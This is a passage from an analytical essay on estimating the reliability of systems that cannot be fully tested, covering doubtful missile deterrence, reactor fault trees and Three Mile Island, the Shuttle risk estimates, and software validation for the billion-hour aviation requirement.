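A weapon that may not work can seem useless to its owner and still deter an opponent. Suppose both think that a missile has a 20 percent chance of destroying a city. A general who had to rely on it would call it useless, but an opponent considering an attack would face a one-in-five risk of losing the city. If the attack is worth a tenth as much to the opponent as the city, any risk above 10 percent should deter the attack. By this reasoning, North Korea can deter its opponents without proving that its re-entry vehicles work, as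 long as they cannot rule it out.

India's case is easier still to judge, because nobody in the dispute doubts that its fission bombs work. The area an explosion devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 25-kiloton bomb devastates about a quarter of the area of a 200-kiloton one. That is a serious loss for a military planner, but the smaller bomb would still do terrible damage to a city. Santhanam called it farcical to put a 25-kiloton warhead on a missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, but his objection concerns how much damage India must threaten, not whether its weapons work.

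The argument weakens when the doubt is about a fault that all the missiles would share. If the 20 percent is the chance that the re-entry vehicle's design works at all, building more missiles does not raise it. An opponent with good intelligence and defences can reduce it further. Suppose North Korea has eight missiles, and the opponent expects to destroy six of them before launch and to intercept each of the other two with a probability of 0.75. The risk falls to

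0.2 × (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.09,

which is below the 10 percent that was enough to deter it.

Doubt about whether a country's missiles work can also invite an attack, because an opponent who expects them to become dependable in a few years has a reason to strike while they would probably still fail. The opponent may also learn more from a test than the missiles' owner does. If American sensors detected the vehicle breaking up in 2017 and North Korea received no signal from it, the United States had the better estimate of whether North Korea's deterrent worked.

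An unproven weapon is also better suited to retaliation than to threats of first use. A state that has already suffered a nuclear attack loses little by firing a missile that may fail. A state that fires first, for instance to stop a conventional invasion, risks provoking full retaliation without having done any damage. Its opponent knows this and has more reason to treat the threat as a bluff.

History is little help in weighing these points. The United States did not attack China between China's first nuclear test and its live missile shot, and it has not attacked North Korea since that country's first nuclear test in 2006. But North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul, which would deter an attack even if all its ICBMs failed. Kim behaves as though doubt about his weapons were harmful. At the October 2026 launch he said that North Korea must "constantly and repeatedly make the enemy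 recognize the reliability" of its weapons.

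## Reactors, the Space Shuttle and flight software: estimating failures that cannot be tested for

A state that doubts its missiles can, at least in principle, test-fire more of them. Builders of nuclear reactors, crewed spacecraft and airliners have a harder task, because they must show that a disaster will almost never happen, and no test programme is long enough to measure a failure expected once in a million years. Like missile planners, they estimated the odds from partial evidence, but they could later compare some of their estimates with years of real use.

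### Adding up small failures

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling fails, the fuel melts and can release radioactivity. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC also wanted to know how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how hard this was to estimate. A poll of experts gave about one in a million per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. In the 1960s a contractor using the limited operating data could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. Another method gave between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion, and the AEC's staff judged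 the estimates useless.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees. Bell Labs had developed these diagrams in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016) lists Minuteman among the projects that used them. Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory role, published it.

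The team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching at each safety system on whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers rarely have failure statistics for a whole system but often have them for parts such as pumps and valves.

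NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains the method with a simplified example in which a large cooling pipe breaks. Whether the core melts then depends on electric power and on the emergency cooling. The safety systems need alternating current to drive the equipment and direct current to control it. Losing either is enough to stop them, so the two probabilities very nearly add. The example gives each a value of 0.001:

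0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so those two probabilities multiply. Illustrative values of 0.02 for the grid and 0.05 for the diesels give the 0.001 in the sum. Suppose the plant also has two identical emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails once in 100 attempts. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance of a melt after the pipe breaks is then about 0.002 + 0.0001 = 0.0021. If such a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, this accident should melt a core about once in 5 million reactor-years.

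### What shared causes do to the tree

The multiplications are valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a mechanic who services them on the same day and leaves both valves shut. The chance of losing both is then 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate ones, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the earlier figure. Adding a third pump would hardly help, because the mechanic could leave its valve shut too.

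If an earthquake breaks the pipe and also brings down the grid, the probability of losing the grid is 1 instead of 0.02, and the plant has only its diesel generators for power.

| Assumption | Power fails | Both pumps fail | Core melts after the break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All failures independent | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| A tenth of pump failures shared | 0.002 | 0.0011 | 0.0031 |
| The same, and the grid is already down | 0.051 | 0.0011 | 0.052 |

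The chance of a melt has risen 25-fold, although every component is as reliable as before. Rasmussen's team warned that assuming failures are independent could cause serious errors, and looked for shared causes at every step, such as one operator handling several systems or steam filling a room full of equipment. In several systems, human and maintenance errors mattered more than broken hardware. The team also admitted that nobody could prove a tree complete, since the analyst has to stop adding branches somewhere.

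A few hundred reactor-years of experience was not enough to give failure rates for most parts, so the team borrowed rates from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. Those rates did not necessarily represent reactor conditions, so the team raised them for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. It treated most of the rates as uncertain by a factor of three or ten either way, then had a computer draw values at random from those ranges many times to see how much the answer varied.

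The study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Officials had long assumed one in a million, and Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen. Small leaks, human errors and common causes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had worried about most. The executive summary was more reassuring, estimating that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would. Critics objected that it compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with a highly uncertain calculation.

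### Review and accident

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimated risk, and had treated failures with a common cause inadequately, which lowered it. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later estimated that the melt probability was most likely 12 times too high and the error range 13 times too narrow.

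Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers and later a co-author of the 1987 proposal for a low-threshold test ban, went further than the others. He doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. When Rasmussen's team finished, American reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the zero-failure rule, this record excluded only rates above about one in 67 reactor-years at 95 percent confidence. The study's figure was 300 times lower, a difference that came entirely from its trees.

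In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. On 28 March, after a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained out through it. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

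At Three Mile Island, a small leak combined with human error, the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had ranked high. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect that finding. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) credits the accident with rescuing the study from irrelevance. The accident was better evidence for the study's ranking of accidents than for its estimate of how often cores melt. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 years in total, and at the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by that point was about one in 50.

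The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate would predict one meltdown. Major accidents have produced five, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. At Fukushima an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. This is close to the last row of the table, and it means the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident. The study's figure was probably too optimistic for the world as a whole, but by a factor of a few, while the one-in-a-million figure was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

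American weapons laboratories estimate a warhead's reliability from that of its parts in much the same way. But a reactor runs all year, so its faults show up in daily work. Engineers learn from near misses which branches of the tree matter, and they correct the overall estimate after the rare accident. A missile in its silo produces no such record of boost, re-entry or detonation.

### A reactor built to lose its coolant

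Engineers could use fault trees to estimate how often the emergency pumps would start, but not whether the water would reach the fuel. In small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without cooling the core. The results embarrassed the AEC, which was about to defend its cooling rules in public hearings.

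The government was already building a better test, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho. It was a working reactor with a heat output of 50 megawatts, about one-sixtieth that of a large commercial plant. Engineers simulated a broken pipe by opening fast valves, then let the emergency system respond. They began without nuclear heat and ran the first loss-of-coolant experiment with a nuclear core in December 1978. The emergency water reached the fuel, which stayed several hundred degrees below the regulatory limit of about 1,200°C and cooled sooner than the computer programs had predicted. After the Three Mile Island accident, the engineers also tested small leaks. In the last experiment, in 1985, they deliberately overheated a bundle of fuel rods until the rods broke down.

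LOFT tested the real physics, but in a reactor much smaller than a commercial one. A vessel with a sixtieth of the volume of another of the same shape has about four times as much wall area per litre of water, so heat stored in the metal matters more. LOFT's fuel rods were also only about half as long as commercial ones. Some researchers suspected that the temperature sensors on the outside of the rods had helped to cool them, making the results look better. Engineers therefore used LOFT mainly to check their computer programs, then relied on the programs for full-sized plants.

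The weapons laboratories use subcritical experiments and laser fusion for the same purpose. LOFT's engineers, however, could run the whole accident with a nuclear core and continue until the fuel failed. The laboratories cannot run an equivalent test on even a small warhead as long as the United States does not conduct nuclear explosions.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA also tried fault trees in the 1960s but, according to Bartel, backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. Twenty years later, people at NASA gave estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of a thousand. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

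The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

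The higher estimate of risk was based on past flights. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuelled rockets, of which 121 had failed, or 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket and 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials replied that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

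Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail varied in the same way. Engineers at the NASA centre responsible for the engines put it at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The NASA figures fit MacKenzie's "certainty trough", since the managers, who relied on the evidence without producing it, had the least doubt. The manufacturer's low figure suggests that a commercial stake can matter as much as distance from the work.

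Flights alone could not have settled the argument before the accident, because 24 flights without a loss were almost certain if the managers were right and still likely if the engineers were right.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |

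This count leaves out a warning sign. Engineers who recovered the boosters after they parachuted into the sea found that hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves by treating this erosion as a sign of resilience. He compared it to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Some officials argued that erosion had gone only a third of the way through a ring, which left a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was meant to carry, the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

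The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003, when it broke up on re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and managers had again grown used to it. Two losses in 135 flights is 1 in 68. With a 95 percent bound at each end, the record is compatible with a risk from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 380. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 falls inside that range, but the managers' figure is far outside it. NASA later estimated the risk at around 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last.

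American planners assigned a probability of 1.0 to the survival of Polaris submarines, and the laboratories assign a factor of 1 to the nuclear part of a warhead. As with the shuttle managers, people in authority declared near certainty in both cases, though the laboratories have better grounds. The managers counted an eroded seal as a success, while officials discount a failed Trident launch as a fault of the test. These are opposite errors, but both make the system look more reliable.

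The Shuttle was also largely reusable. NASA flew the whole system with a crew, recovered most of the hardware and could inspect it for damage after every flight. A missile test ends with the missile on the seabed or in pieces, so engineers could not tell a seal that came within a third of failing from one that worked perfectly, unless the seal had a sensor on it.

### A billion hours

Airliners with electronic flight controls depend on software, and aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict limit is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours over 30 years, so a critical system that just met the limit would have a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in that time. Each aircraft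 has many such systems.

Software does not wear out. A fault is there from the day a programmer writes it, and it does its harm when the right combination of inputs arrives. Testers can treat the arrival of such inputs as random and count hours without failure, as they would for a light bulb. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a billion hours is

1,000,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 114,000 years.

At the permitted rate, one computer running day and night would fail on average once in about 114,000 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse, testers would need three times as long without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 10,000 computers running in parallel, the test would take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a limit ten times stricter and calculated that testing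 ten copies would take 114,000 years to produce one expected failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian updating, the method that shifted the imagined sceptic's view of Polaris. For someone who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for a time t without failing has an even chance of running for another t. Such a person must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for another billion. Someone who starts with a favourable opinion can reach the same confidence after fewer hours, but that confidence then rests mostly on the opinion, which needs evidence of its own.

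Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. The most frequent faults show up first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers had run the program for 22 times its expected failure-free time by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen in a regular pattern with each repair and extended the trend to the aviation limit. Reaching that limit would have taken 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

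### Why separate versions fail together

Engineers guard against hardware failure with spare units, and many hoped to do the same with software. Three teams write the same program separately, the aircraft runs all three versions, and a vote overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each version runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, at least two versions are wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion, or about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could then establish each version's error rate with an ordinary amount of testing and calculate the system's failure rate from those figures. But if the three versions always went wrong on the same inputs, the vote would never catch an error, and the system would fail about once in 280 hours.

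John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 versions written from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Separately written versions of a program can fail together even if the programmers don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version gets half of the hard inputs wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails once in 2,000 inputs. Any two versions both get a quarter of the hard inputs wrong, so they fail together once in 4,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 4 million. Extra versions still reduce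 failures, but by much less than they would if the failures were independent.

Testers also cannot measure how often versions fail together and allow for it. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would estimate one system failure in about 33 million hours, which is over 300 times too optimistic. To show that joint failures are rarer than one in a billion hours, they would have to test for billions of hours, which is what they were trying to avoid.

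Nuclear planners also multiply failure probabilities when they aim two missiles at one target. The review of warheads by two design laboratories using different computer programs is a closer parallel to the software experiments. Those experiments suggest that agreement between the laboratories is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges, because the same physics is hard for both. Programmers can run the complete, unaltered flight program as often as they like at almost no cost, and copies of it do not age, whereas the laboratories can only simulate a warhead's explosion, and warheads change with time.

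### When the test is possible

The argument against testing applies to programs that run continuously and must almost never fail, but some critical software acts only on rare occasions. A reactor's shutdown program may face a real emergency a few times a year, so its reliability depends on the chance that it fails when called on. Engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies in a day to estimate that chance. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though not in all, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

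The table applies the zero-failure rule, at 95 percent confidence and with one simulated emergency per second.

| Permitted failures | Clean trials needed | Time on one computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors were never to credit safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, a level that testers can plausibly demonstrate. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) give stricter requirements for whole protection systems: one failure in 10 million demands for the Sizewell B reactor and one in a billion for a newer British design. They add that cheap, fast computers have made very long tests easier, and that the doubt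 is then whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the software's responses is correct.

Aviation regulators instead told manufacturers how to write, check and document software, and did not require proof of its failure rate because nobody could supply it. Littlewood and Strigini caricatured this in 1993 as demanding a very low probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, reports that a British regulator admitted the Airbus A320's software could not be fully verified. The paper calls for designers to keep the number of interacting parts small, so that mathematical proof and reliability analysis have some chance of working.

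The reliability of a bridge is easier to establish than that of software because materials mostly behave smoothly. A beam that holds 40 tonnes will hold 39, so an engineer can test it at a high load and trust it at lower ones, or make each new bridge only slightly longer than the last. A program, however, may handle the number 40 correctly and fail on 39. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that extra strength, the bridge-builder's main protection against the unknown, has no clear equivalent in software. A nuclear warhead is somewhere between the two, because it tolerates small changes as a beam does, but only up to a performance cliff.

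### Arguing from mixed evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument that combines tests, proofs, experience with similar products and the quality of the work. Even the combined evidence can be too weak. If a company's method has produced ten good programs out of ten, and we had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the eleventh is good is 11/12, or about 92 percent, far below the confidence needed for a one-in-a-billion claim.

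In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini emphasized instead the probability that a program has no dangerous fault at all. Careful design and mathematical proof are direct evidence of this, but weak evidence of whether a faulty program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 99 percent sure that a program has no such faults, and it then runs for a million hours without failing. Testing alone would support a limit of about three failures per million hours. With the 99 percent included, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about four in a billion, even if the remaining 1 percent of doubt falls on the worst possible failure rate. The risk stays small because a fault that strikes often would probably have caused a failure already, and one that strikes very rarely adds little risk.

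Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby used the same idea to rescue part of the case for separate versions. They paired a complex system with a very simple one. Suppose tests show that the complex one fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and engineers see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one has any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

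or one in 10 million. Here the multiplication is legitimate, because the simple system either has a fault or has none, and a hard input does not change which. The weak point moves to the two estimates. If the same experts made both and share a mistaken belief, both figures may be too low.

This reasoning depends on whether the 99 percent is justified. Littlewood and Strigini were discouraged that the industry had gathered so little evidence on this. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. JASON proposed that a historian count the surprising nuclear tests, which would have provided the same kind of evidence for warheads.

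Airlines test their software every day by flying with it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft logs more than 3 million hours a year, and crews report what goes wrong. Passengers have already taken the risk by the time those reports arrive, and such a fleet would need 300 years to log a billion hours, but the reports can expose a bad program within months.

Nuclear forces have much looser reliability requirements than aviation, but their accident requirements are as strict. Since 1968 American rules have required that a warhead in normal storage and handling have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by accident over its whole life. If 3,700 warheads each went 30 years without such an explosion, the zero-failure rule would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 1,200 per lifetime. Showing that the risk is a further 800,000 times lower depends on analysis, much of it using fault trees,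 and on the assumption that a warhead's separate safety devices do not fail from the same cause.
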